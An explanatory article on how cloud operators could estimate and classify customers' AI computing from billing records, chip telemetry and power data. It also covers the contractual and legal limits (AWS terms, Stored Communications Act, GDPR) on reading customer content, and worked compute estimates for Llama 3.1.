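# Monitoring AI workloads from cloud and data-center usage data without reading customers' private data

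## What a data-center operator can see of a customer's AI work

Monitoring AI workloads from usage data means working out how much AI computing a company did, and of what kind, from records that a data center routinely produces. These records cover the chips a customer rented, the hours billed, the volume of network traffic, the electricity used and measurements of chip activity. They do not include the customer's code, training data, prompts or finished model. Interest in the subject grew once governments began writing rules based on the amount of computing used to build a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites Executive Order 14110, which from October 2023 until January 2025 required developers to tell the US government about any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Under such a rule, the government has to trust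 the developer's figure unless somebody else can check it, and the company that runs the data center, the operator, is an obvious candidate to do so.

### How companies rent AI chips

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU), is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time. This suits modern AI models because most of their arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split into multiplications and additions that run in parallel. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP ("floating-point" refers to the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). Researchers measure an amount of computing in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

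In the research literature, a node is a server that holds several AI chips, often eight, along with general-purpose processors, storage and network connections. Nodes that can work together over a fast network form a cluster, and a data center is the building that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early 2024 developers trained the most advanced models on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips.

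Building all this is expensive, so many AI developers rent. The operator may offer virtual machines, using its own software, called a hypervisor, to divide up each physical server and keep customers apart. Or it may offer "bare metal", where the customer gets the whole server and controls all the software on it, while the operator still controls the network. Customers can rent on demand, by the second or the hour, or reserve machines for days or months. The natural unit of account is the chip-hour, which is one chip allocated to one customer for one hour. A hundred chips allocated for a day make 2,400 chip-hours, whether or not the customer uses them.

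### Training and inference

An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets them over a long series of steps, each with three parts. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of examples through the model and measures how far the output is from the desired one. In the backward pass, it works back through the same calculation to find whether slightly increasing each weight would make the error larger or smaller. In the weight update, it adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Inference, which means using a finished model to answer a question, needs only the forward pass.

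The backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass because, at each layer, it calculates how the error depends on both the layer's weights and its inputs. A training step therefore takes roughly three times the arithmetic of a forward pass over the same data. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a physical constraint on anyone who wants to hide training, since the extra arithmetic uses energy. Training also differs from inference in other ways that equipment can detect. When many chips train one model together, they have to combine the results of their backward passes before updating the weights, which creates traffic on the network between machines. The weights in memory also keep changing during training, while they stay fixed during inference.

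Training and inference are harder to separate in practice. Heim and colleagues divide the life of a model into design, training, enhancement and deployment. Enhancement refines a trained model on a smaller dataset. It uses the same three-part step as training, so a customer who is "training" may only be adapting a model somebody else built. Reinforcement learning, one method of enhancement, mixes inference and training in a single job. It has the model produce outputs, then adjusts the weights according to how well those outputs scored.

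### Two questions, and who asks them

An observer of usage records wants to estimate how much computing a customer did, which Heim and colleagues call "compute accounting", and to judge what kind it was, which they call "workload classification". Each is of some use without the other. For example, the most operations a customer's chips could have performed in a month is an upper limit on the size of any training run on them that month, whatever the chips were doing. But an observer cannot tell from a total in FLOP whether the chips ran one large training run, a dozen small ones, or a public chatbot service.

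Operators need to know what customers are running so they can send correct bills, find faulty machines and advise customers on using the hardware better. Regulators want to know because of rules like the executive order, which also told US operators to report foreign customers who trained a model above the threshold. Some proposals for an international agreement would restrict large training runs but not inference, and a state that signed might want to know which of the two its rivals' chips were doing. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large investments in computing, made without openness about their use, could create suspicion and push competing countries to invest more. They add that openness could intensify the race in certain cases. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that cloud operators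 may themselves want to show that nobody used their chips for a large unreported run.

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that operators should act as intermediaries between AI companies and governments, roughly as banks do in policing money laundering. Heim and colleagues give them four jobs: keeping AI systems secure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off those who break the rules. One operator typically serves several AI firms and can already identify the few customers large enough to matter from its sales figures, so a regulator would deal with fewer companies and leave most customers alone. An operator could keep the records itself and disclose them only in response to a legal demand or evidence of a violation. How well the scheme can work depends on what operators know about their customers' activity.

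### The layers of information

*Governing Through the Cloud* sorts what an operator knows about a customer's AI work into layers and rates each by how easily the customer could falsify it. Its account dates from March 2024. It draws on published privacy policies and, for the technical measurements, partly on interviews with six commercial operators between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Layer | Examples | Why the operator has it | Could a customer falsify it? |
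|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Billing, fraud prevention, legal duties | Yes, much of it |
| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Setting up the machines and charging for them | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between machines | Finding faults, maintenance | Only by altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
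| Machine and chip readings | Activity of the chip's cores, use of its memory | Tuning and fault-finding, at some operators | Only by altering the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| Content | Code, data, training settings | Operators do not normally retain or inspect it | Unclear; depends on the method of checking |

A customer can give a false name on a form, but it cannot falsify the number of chips it rented, because the operator allocates the chips and keeps the record. The customer also has no access to the power and network meters, but it can make a training run look like something else in their readings by running it inefficiently. Heim and colleagues suggest that the waste might deter customers from doing this on a job that costs tens of millions of dollars, but they give no measurements.

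The billing layer is thus the most dependable, but it is coarse. It shows what a customer could have computed, and estimating what it did compute requires further assumptions about how heavily it used the chips. The list of identity information is long, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because a determined customer can invent much of it. Heim and colleagues answer that very large customers are few, so an operator could feasibly investigate each one, including who ultimately owns the company.

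The bottom of the table covers customer content, which operators do not access, by design and by contract, except in narrow cases such as a legal order. Sastry and colleagues observe that a chip receives only very low-level instructions, so even monitoring from inside the chip would not fully show what a customer is running. The most direct sign of training would be the weights changing in memory. Heim and colleagues thought this would be hard for a customer to disguise, but in 2024 no operator had a way to observe it.

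### What operators' documents show now

Operators' current documentation mostly matches the 2024 table and shows how much the middle layers vary between companies. The documentation describes what customers can look up themselves, so operators may see more than it lists.

Google Cloud's offering is the most detailed of the four considered here. For its newer AI machines, Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* lists the power draw, temperature and activity of each chip, and the bytes that pass within and between "blocks" of machines. Two of the machine types also have counters from the network switches, many labelled with the reservation they belong to. Another metric gives the seconds a job spent on productive work, for which the documentation's example is a forward or backward pass during training. This metric would nearly show what kind of work a job was doing,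 except that the customer has to set it up for its own workload.

How far an operator can rely on a reading depends on where it comes from. *GCE GPU monitoring guide*, a 2026 post by abhijithmp and Abhay_Ketkar on Google's developer forum, separates "out-of-band" readings, which Google takes from its own infrastructure, from "in-band" readings, which come from a program running inside the customer's operating system. A customer who controls that operating system can presumably stop the program or tamper with it, so in-band readings deserve less trust than the 2024 table gives to chip readings in general. In 2024 Heim and colleagues also expected chip readings to be difficult to collect on bare-metal machines, but according to the guide, Google's monitoring now covers bare metal on supported chip types. It excludes "spot" machines, the cheap spare capacity that Google can reclaim at any time.

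Amazon Web Services (AWS), by contrast, collects little by default about the AI chips themselves. AWS's *CloudWatch metrics that are available for your instances* lists the standard readings as processor use, network bytes and disk activity at five-minute intervals, with GPU power as a percentage of the maximum on only some machine types. Temperature, memory use and power in watts are collected through a program that the customer configures, according to AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*. The same document defines GPU utilisation as the share of time during which at least one program was running on the chip. Compute accounting instead needs the share of the chip's theoretical peak speed that a workload achieves, which can be low even when the chip is busy all day.

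CoreWeave, which rents out large clusters of AI chips, is at the other end. It pre-installs Nvidia's monitoring tool on all servers, according to its hardware documentation of June 2026. It gathers more than 200 million readings a second across all customers, and gives health and performance as the purpose. Crusoe, a smaller rival, falls in between. Its *Metrics* describes automatic collection every 60 seconds, but according to its *Virtual Machines Metrics*, each plain virtual machine needs a monitoring program on it.

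Operators also differ in how long they keep records. Crusoe keeps its infrastructure readings for 30 days. Google Cloud's privacy notice of April 2026 distinguishes "Customer Data", the material a customer provides for processing, from "Service Data", which covers account details, payments, settings and technical information about usage. Google keeps most Service Data for up to 180 days and payment records typically for at least five years. An investigator who arrives a year after a training run may therefore find little more than payment records.

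### Who controls the machine

Everything so far assumes that the operator is honest and that the customer may not be. Rahman and Tajdari, who built a classifier to detect training from nine standard chip readings, describe this case. Their cloud customer controls the software it runs, but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. The customer can therefore disguise its workload but cannot tamper with the instruments that measure it.

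Rahman and Tajdari also consider an operator that hides training from an outside verifier, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector. The operator controls all the software on the machine and decides what runs when. The ratings in the table don't apply here, because they describe what a customer could falsify. Billing data are the hardest layer for a customer to fake, but the operator keeps those records itself. Chip readings pass through software that the operator can rewrite. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results carry over only if the hardware guarantees that the operator cannot switch off, alter or invent readings, and that software alone cannot provide this guarantee. With it, they expect detection to work about as well as it does against a customer, because the backward pass uses the same energy in both cases.

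Other researchers look for measurements that depend less on the operator's cooperation. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared and colleagues (2026) note that existing GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, so they test the chip's timing and memory behaviour instead. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a current probe that the verifier owns and attaches to the power supply of a single GPU, while the operator keeps full control of the chip.

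The operator and the customer can also be the same firm. In 2024 Google was building data centers for its own AI products and Meta ran computing mainly for internal use, while OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to their operators, Microsoft and Amazon. Heim and colleagues include in-house computing in their scheme so that a company cannot escape it by declining to call itself a customer. They concede that a firm reporting on itself or a close partner has unusually strong reasons to report falsely, and they suggest whistleblower protection and direct inspection by the regulator. The operator is then not an independent intermediary, and the regulator faces the harder of Rahman and Tajdari's two cases. Several of the largest AI developers are in this position, so a method that works only against customers would miss some of the training runs regulators most want to know about.

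## Why operators do not read customers' code and data

An operator that read its customers' code could usually tell whether a job was training without having to infer it from power use. Heim and colleagues considered giving operators direct access to code and data, and rejected it as unacceptable. Operators face four obstacles to such access: their contracts with customers, communications and privacy law, the technical difficulty of looking inside a customer's machines, and the harm that looking could do. A new statute could override the contracts and much of the existing law, and the technical difficulty is smaller than it first appears. The potential harm is the most serious obstacle, because a statute would not remove it.

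### What operators promise in their contracts

In its customer agreement, last updated on 1 June, AWS (2026) promises not to access or use a customer's content "except as necessary to maintain or provide the Services" or to comply with the law or a binding government order. Its rule on disclosure is stricter, allowing AWS to give content to a government or anyone else only as necessary to comply with the law or a binding order. AWS must tell the customer about the order unless the law forbids it.

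The agreement defines content as software, data, text, audio, video and images, along with any computational results the customer derives from them. A model's weights result from running training software on data, so the promise should cover the weights as well as the code and data. Content doesn't include names, billing details and other account information, which AWS's separate privacy notice covers. Power and network readings don't clearly belong to either category, since the customer neither uploads them nor supplies them when opening an account. An operator can therefore count chip-hours without accessing content as the agreement defines it, but would need one of the exceptions to open a training script.

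The maintenance exception covers cases such as an engineer coming across a customer's files while repairing a failed machine. Heim and colleagues note that operators typically audit such access, recording who looked, when, and whether they were authorised. An operator would struggle to present a search for secret training runs as maintenance. But if a statute required the search, the exception for legal compliance would apply without any change to the contract. AWS can also change the agreement by posting a new version, which binds customers who keep using the service. The contract is therefore good evidence of what AWS does now, but it gives customers little protection if the policy changes.

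AWS doesn't need to read content to act, either. It can suspend a customer immediately after giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability. Usage records alone might support such a decision.

AWS's position seems typical, since in 2024 Heim and colleagues cited other operators' terms of service for the same general rule.

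### US law restricts disclosure more than reading

The main US statute here is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, found in the U.S. Code chapter *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*. It makes it a crime to access stored communications without authorisation, but exempts conduct that the service provider itself authorises, so an operator that reads content on its own systems does not commit this offence. The Act places tighter restrictions on what the operator may then disclose to others.

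These restrictions depend on the type of service. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) places cloud computing companies among "remote computing services", the Act's term for businesses that offer the public computer storage or processing. Such a company may not knowingly disclose the content of customers' communications to anybody. It may not knowingly give a government its other records about a customer, but under a later subsection of the U.S. Code it may give those records to anyone else. As far as this Act is concerned, then, an operator could sell a market analyst a list of its largest customers and their chip-hours, but it could not volunteer the same list to an AI regulator. (Its contracts or other privacy laws might well prevent the sale.)

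| Information | May the operator volunteer it to a US government body? | May it give it to others? | What can the government use to demand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of communications | No, with exceptions | No, with exceptions | A warrant or, with notice to the customer, a court order or subpoena |
| Detailed records about a customer | No, with exceptions | Yes | A warrant or court order |
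| Name, address, payment details, session times, types of service used | No, with exceptions | Yes | A subpoena is enough |

The exceptions allow an operator to disclose either kind of information with the customer's consent, to protect its own rights or property, or in an emergency that it believes in good faith to involve a danger of death or serious injury. It may also give the police content that it obtained inadvertently and appears to relate to a crime, but this is unlikely to cover what an operator finds by searching customers' machines for illegal training. Consent looks more promising, since an operator could ask for it when it rents out a very large cluster.

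Statistics are easier to share. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department holds that the ban on voluntary disclosure does not cover aggregate, de-identified data that exclude content and reveal nothing about any particular customer. An operator could presumably tell the government how many chip-hours its customers together used for training, unless one customer used nearly all of them.

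The legal requirements for government access to records vary. To get a court order, the government must offer specific facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the material is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation, which a regulator making routine checks would not have. A subpoena requires less and can obtain information including the length and type of service, which is close to the billing data an operator would use for compute accounting. A government body can also require an operator to preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if it renews the request, while it seeks the legal papers. That could matter a good deal where an operator such as Crusoe keeps infrastructure readings for only 30 days.

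It is less certain how well the Act fits AI workloads. It protects communications that a customer sends electronically to the operator for storage or processing, and material that computers create by processing them. That wording can be read to cover both an uploaded dataset and the weights trained on it, but Congress wrote it long before customers rented AI chips. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service's *Cloud Computing* found relatively few court cases on cloud services. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes a new definition of "processing services" to suit modern computing, and a single rule requiring the government to get a warrant to compel disclosure of content. Because the Act covers services offered to the public, it appears not to cover a company that trains models on its own chips for its own use.

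Routine inspection might weaken the customer's legal position. The Act protects stored content when the provider holds it solely to supply storage or processing and has no authority to access it for other services. In July 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that Snap and Meta fall outside the Act's limits on disclosure because their business models involve accessing customers' data for their own purposes. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, criticised the decision for upsetting a decades-old understanding, and the digital-rights group EFF asked the state's Supreme Court to overrule it. The case concerned social media companies, and a court might treat inspection under a legal duty differently. But by the same reasoning, if an operator's terms let it inspect AI workloads for its own purposes, the Act might no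 longer stop it from disclosing them.

### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to restricting whether operators can read customers' data. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a company puts personal data on rented machines, it is normally the controller and the operator is its processor. Article 28 requires a contract under which the processor acts only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires something else. An operator that opened a training dataset to check up on its customer would be pursuing its own purpose, so it would count as a controller for that activity and need its own legal basis for using the data.

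The GDPR protects the people described in the data more than it protects the customer. A dataset scraped from the web will contain a lot of personal information, but a training script or a collection of protein sequences may contain none, in which case the GDPR does not stop an operator from reading it. The GDPR's exception for legal duties is narrower than the one in the AWS agreement, because it covers only duties under EU or member-state law. If the US ordered American operators to inspect all customer content, those with European customers could be unable to obey both the order and the GDPR.

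Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general obligation on "intermediary services" to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. The Act's preamble names cloud computing as an example of a hosting service, which is one kind of intermediary. But the Act defines hosting as storing information at a customer's request, so the article clearly covers rented storage, while its application to chips rented for computation is less clear.

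Where Article 8 applies, a member state could not order an operator to search every customer's machines for unreported training runs. It could still issue an order about a particular customer, and Article 8 does not stop an operator from inspecting voluntarily. A law that made operators screen all their customers' chip-hour records for developers who had broken a reporting rule could also count as a general obligation to look for illegal activity, even though nobody would read any content. The EU could allow such screening by writing an exception into a later regulation.

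### What an operator could read

Customers can encrypt their files in storage and on the network, and the AWS agreement leaves that choice to them. But an ordinary processor has to decrypt data before working on it, so code and training data are readable in the server's memory during a run. On a virtual machine, the operator's hypervisor manages that memory and can read it. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that prevents the operator from reading memory while a job is running, but it protects only customers who use it.

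The operator still cannot see everything. During training, the weights are in the AI chips' own memory most of the time, and the hypervisor does not normally manage that memory when it assigns whole chips to a customer. On a bare-metal server, the operator has no hypervisor. The operator could require the customer to install an inspection program, but a customer with something to hide could tamper with it or give it harmless files to inspect.

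The volume of data is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because an inspector wouldn't need to read it all. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster of 20,000 holds 1.6 million gigabytes, and much of it changes at every training step. But the machines in a large training run mostly execute copies of the same program on different pieces of data, so a few samples would show what that program was. Many developers also use the same public training libraries, and current AI models can read code much faster than people can.

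A better objection is that the material is hard to interpret. Developers usually convert text into lists of integers before training, so even a dataset of ordinary English looks meaningless without the conversion table. The weights themselves don't show what the model can do. A customer can also compile its code into a form that strips out helpful names, or store one program and run another. A determined expert with full access could get past these measures, but an operator would have to find such an expert for each suspicious customer. Operators therefore can't read everything cheaply and reliably, but they could still read some things on some machines.

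### What inspection would put at risk

Stolen weights can save a thief most of the cost of developing a model, because anyone with suitable chips can run them. Heim and colleagues judge that operators' ordinary security, combined with good practice by the customer, probably keeps out most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against expert hackers backed by a government. An inspection system would give such hackers a better target. To be useful, it would need privileged access to many AI developers' machines, and anyone who took control of it would gain the same access.

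The operator may compete with its customer. Under the AWS agreement, both sides keep the right to develop products that compete with the other's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out chips and build AI models, so inspecting a developer's code would reveal its training methods to a rival. The operator could separate its inspectors from its model-builders, but the customer would largely have to trust that it had done so.

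Reading inference data would expose the customer's users as well as the customer. When a company runs a chatbot on rented chips, those chips process its users' prompts, which can include medical questions and confidential work documents. These users have no contract with the operator and may not know who it is.

Governments can also order an operator to hand over any content it can read. The law firm Willkie explains that under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider must generally comply with valid legal process for information it controls, wherever that information is stored. Heim and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to misuse any access that an oversight scheme gave them, because the most advanced models have commercial and strategic value. They point to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, under which Chinese companies must assist the intelligence services when directed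 to, and to US orders in 2022 that required Microsoft to provide access to more than 42,000 accounts under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Neither example involved AI oversight, but they show that both governments have the legal means to exploit whatever an operator can see.

Customers might leave if operators read their code and data. Heim and colleagues warn that if one country acts alone, operators and customers may move to places with lighter rules, and that the riskiest projects would have the most reason to go. They don't estimate how many would move, and tens of thousands of chips on a fast network are hard to replace at short notice. Their warning also applies to monitoring based only on usage records. But a developer that lets its operator count chip-hours could reasonably refuse to let it read the weights, and the largest developers can afford to build their own data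 centers.

### When operators do look

Operators already inspect some customer content, which weakens any claim that they cannot or must not do so. For example, Google Cloud's Virtual Machine Threat Detection searches the memory of virtual machines for software that mines cryptocurrency. It works through the hypervisor, without running a program on the customer's machine, and compares the memory's contents with patterns from known mining software.

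This scanning is close to what inspecting AI workloads would require, but the circumstances differ. Customers choose the security package that includes it, and they receive the results. They have good reason to want them, because the miner is usually an intruder who has broken into the account and left its owner to pay the bill. The scan looks for a particular kind of program and raises an alert if it finds one, so nobody at Google has to read the rest of the memory. It also does not cover Google's confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hypervisor cannot read.

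Child sexual abuse material is a harder case because the operator acts against the customer. Heim and colleagues describe operators as having legal obligations to detect and report it, but the US statute requires providers only to report material they know about, not to search for it. The Stored Communications Act lets them send the content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives the reports. Providers that do search can match files against digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. As with the mining software, nobody has to interpret the customer's other files to understand a match.

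A court order depends on a person's judgment, but a judge makes that decision before the search and about a particular account. Each of these intrusions is therefore justified by the customer's own interest, a known pattern or a specific suspicion. Routine inspection of AI work would usually have none of these justifications. A scanner could probably recognise common training libraries, much as Google's scanner recognises cryptocurrency miners, but training a model is legal and thousands of customers do it. The same program can run a small experiment or a job large enough to require a report. They differ in how many chips they use and for how long, which the operator can already see in its billing data.

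### What only inspection could find

Operators could learn some things from customers' code and data that they cannot learn from usage records. Heim and colleagues list the training data, the model's architecture and whether the developer ran a particular safety test. None of these can be reliably determined from electricity use or network traffic. Training on DNA sequences and training on novels can involve the same operations on the same chips, and a model that fails a safety test can use as much power as one that passes.

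Governments have already written rules that depend on what kind of data a model is trained on. Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general one, out of concern that even a fairly small model of this kind might help somebody design a pathogen. An operator relying on chip-hours would have to flag every run above the lower threshold, and most of those runs would have nothing to do with biology. Looking at the data could quickly show which runs were biological, unless the customer had disguised it. Heim and colleagues say that operators also need to see code or data to cut off one dangerous model while leaving the rest of a customer's account running.

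Inspection could also help determine whether a workload is training or inference. If usage records were ambiguous, an inspector who found a program calculating gradients and updating weights would have much better evidence of training. Inspection might also reduce false accusations against honest customers.

The case for inspection is therefore strongest when inspection is narrow. Heim and colleagues suggest that an operator could ask a customer to justify suspicious activity. An operator could also require customers renting very large clusters to agree in advance to an examination if their records did not match their declared purpose. Consent would solve most of the problems under the contract and the Stored Communications Act, and the operator could afford experts because so few customers are that large. Consent would do much less to reduce the harm, because those customers have the weights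 most worth stealing. A developer planning to break the rules could also refuse the condition and rent from somebody else. Heim and colleagues would rather have the customer use confidential computing to prove a single fact, such as whether it used a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. In 2024, however, nobody had fully validated the technique for this purpose.

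## Estimating compute from billing records

To bill a customer, a cloud operator must know which chips the customer rented and for how long, but it doesn't need to open the customer's files. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that operators can therefore use ordinary billing data to monitor each customer's computing without further reducing privacy. Applying a rule such as the executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations requires converting the billed hours into operations. This conversion takes two more numbers, only one of which is easy to find.

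### From chip-hours to operations

The calculation is a multiplication:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

The number of chips and the number of seconds they ran come from the bill. Manufacturers publish each model's peak speed, which is the most arithmetic the chip can do in a second. For the server version of Nvidia's H100, it is about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Utilisation, the share of that peak that the workload achieves, is usually well under half in large training runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips.

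At its peak speed, one H100 does about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At 34% utilisation, it does about 1.2 × 10¹⁸. If the customer rents several types of chip, the operator repeats the calculation for each type and adds the results.

An operator with no measurements has to assume a utilisation figure. Heim and colleagues call the result a theoretical compute budget. Assuming 100% gives a ceiling that no workload using that number format on those chips could exceed, while any lower figure gives an estimate that could be too high or too low.

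An empirical budget replaces the assumption with measurements. Counters inside a chip record the instructions it executes, and the flow of data in and out of its memory is a rougher indicator. Power draw can help where neither is available, although it does not rise in proportion to the arithmetic. Heim and colleagues expect empirical accounting to be far more precise, but note that it too gives an upper limit for any one workload, since some of the measured operations may belong to other work.

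### Totals and rates

Heim and colleagues want operators to estimate the rate at which a customer can compute as well as the total. One reason is that a customer could split a training run among several operators so that no single total reached the threshold. The rate also gives earlier warning, because as soon as an operator allocates chips, it knows which customers could cross the threshold. At 34% utilisation, a customer with 5,000 H100s would need nearly two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, while a customer with 50,000 would need about ten weeks.

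Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second if the machines were also connected by a fast enough network. About 101,000 H100s have that combined peak speed at 16-bit precision. At 34% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in 34 days.

### How many chips a 10²⁶ run needs

Suppose a developer wants to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. At 34% utilisation, each H100 does about 336 trillion operations a second, or 2.6 × 10²¹ over the 90 days, so the run needs about 38,000 chips.

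Heim and colleagues also assume H100s, 90 days and 34% utilisation in a footnote, but arrive at around 60,000 chips. They don't state the peak speed they used, but their result implies about 630 trillion operations a second per chip, which is lower than Nvidia's 16-bit rating for even the slower plug-in card version of the H100. They may have allowed for something they don't mention, such as downtime, or made a mistake.

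| Basis for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | Peak speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | Utilisation | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, 16-bit | 989 | 100% | 13,000 |
| Server version, 8-bit | 1,979 | 34% | 19,000 |
| Server version, 16-bit | 989 | 34% | 38,000 |
| Plug-in card, 16-bit | 756 | 34% | 50,000 |
| Heim and colleagues | Not stated (about 630 implied) | 34% | 60,000 |

The discrepancy would matter to a regulator that screened customers by the number of chips they rent. A developer with 60,000 server-version H100s at 34% utilisation would finish in 57 days rather than 90. A regulator that looked only at customers of that size would miss one with 40,000 chips, who could also finish within the 90 days.

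### A test on Llama 3.1

The method needs testing on a run whose chip-hours and true number of operations are both public. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's July 2024 language model with 405 billion weights, is a good candidate. Its model card, or fact sheet, lists 30.84 million H100 chip-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) for pre-training, the main stage of training on a large dataset.

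The FLOP figure is easy to check. In the forward pass, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or piece of a word). The backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per weight per token. Meta trained the model's 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can easily do this calculation, but an operator normally can't because it knows neither the size of the model nor the amount of training data.

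The operator would have the 30.84 million chip-hours. Multiplying them by 3,600 seconds per hour and 989 trillion operations per second gives a ceiling of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is almost three times the true figure and above the 10²⁶ threshold. A regulator that treated the ceiling as an estimate would wrongly accuse Meta of a run above the threshold.

Assuming 34% utilisation gives 3.7 × 10²⁵, which is within a few percent of the published number. That accuracy is partly luck, because 34% happens to be very close to the run's actual average across all its chip-hours, which was about 35% (the true total divided by the ceiling). A more cautious operator might assume anything from 25% to 50%, which gives a range of 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵, all of it below the threshold.

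Measuring the chips' speed would have removed only part of the error. Meta reports utilisation of 38% to 43% while training was under way, and 41% in the configuration that used about 16,000 chips. Applying 41% to all the chip-hours gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a fifth too high. Time lost to faults probably explains part of the difference. Meta counted 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, although it says the chips were training effectively more than 90% of the time. The chip-hours may also include later stages of training that Meta's FLOP figure leaves out.

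The ceiling is more useful for ruling out customers than for showing that they crossed the threshold. A customer using 16-bit arithmetic cannot have performed 10²⁶ operations with fewer than about 28 million H100-hours, however good its software. At 34% utilisation, reaching that total would take about 83 million hours. Between those two figures, whether a customer crossed the threshold depends on its utilisation. The Llama run falls just above the lower figure, so Meta would have needed to sustain 91% utilisation to cross the threshold, more than twice what its engineers achieved. An operator could reasonably dismiss that possibility, but only if it knew that the chips were using 16-bit arithmetic.

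### What the bill leaves out

A bill does not record the number format. An H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic at about 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 8-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic in training its V3 model in 2024. The threshold in the executive order made no distinction between formats. If Meta's chips could have been doing 8-bit arithmetic, the ceiling for its 30.84 million hours doubles to 2.2 × 10²⁶, and a run at 46% of the 8-bit peak would have crossed the line. That is much harder to rule out than 91%. (Nvidia's specifications add to the confusion by also listing 1,979 trillion as the H100's 16-bit speed with "sparsity", a method of skipping zeros that large training runs don't normally use.)

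A bill also doesn't show whether the chips were busy, and a customer may keep some idle on purpose to replace those that fail. Billed hours are a less reliable guide to the work done when the reservation is longer. Idle time makes the compute ceiling too high, so it leads to false suspicion rather than missed runs.

Separating one large job from many small ones is harder, and it matters because only a single run would count towards a threshold for one model. Other administrative records can help. Heim and colleagues suggest checking how the network connects the customer's machines, because machines that cannot communicate are unlikely to be working on the same job. Operators also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, sometimes to charge for it, and this can show whether machines elsewhere took part. But even if a customer's machines could all have worked together, the customer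 may have used them separately.

For inference, the formula's main input is a poor guide to how much work a chip can do. To produce each new token, a chip must read the model's weights and stored results from earlier text from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI has built an index that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, adds that the index rates Nvidia's newer GB300 chip at eight times the older H200, a much bigger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit speed. When Epoch tested the index on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was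 about half the predicted figure. An operator that applied a utilisation rate typical of training to a chatbot service could badly misjudge how many operations the service performed, and even a correct total would be little help in judging how many users it could handle.

Many customers pay to send requests to a model that the operator hosts, rather than renting chips, and their bills count tokens or requests. The operator can convert tokens into operations only if it knows the model's size, and the chips serve many other customers at the same time.

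When a company uses its own hardware, there may be no bill. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on its own cluster, so no independent operator had an invoice for those 30.84 million hours, and the public figure comes from Meta itself. Such a company must still have internal records of which jobs ran on which machines, because it needs them to allocate chips among its teams. A regulator could ask for these records but could not check them against a customer's copy, as it could with an invoice.

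### Why a fixed amount of computing buys more each year

Regulators count operations because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and so possibly more dangerous ones. Heim and colleagues make a similar argument for inference, where more compute means running more copies of a model or running them faster. These relationships change over time, so the number of operations is an imperfect proxy for capability even when the count is exact.

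The price of running AI can change quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, at an estimated 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents per question.

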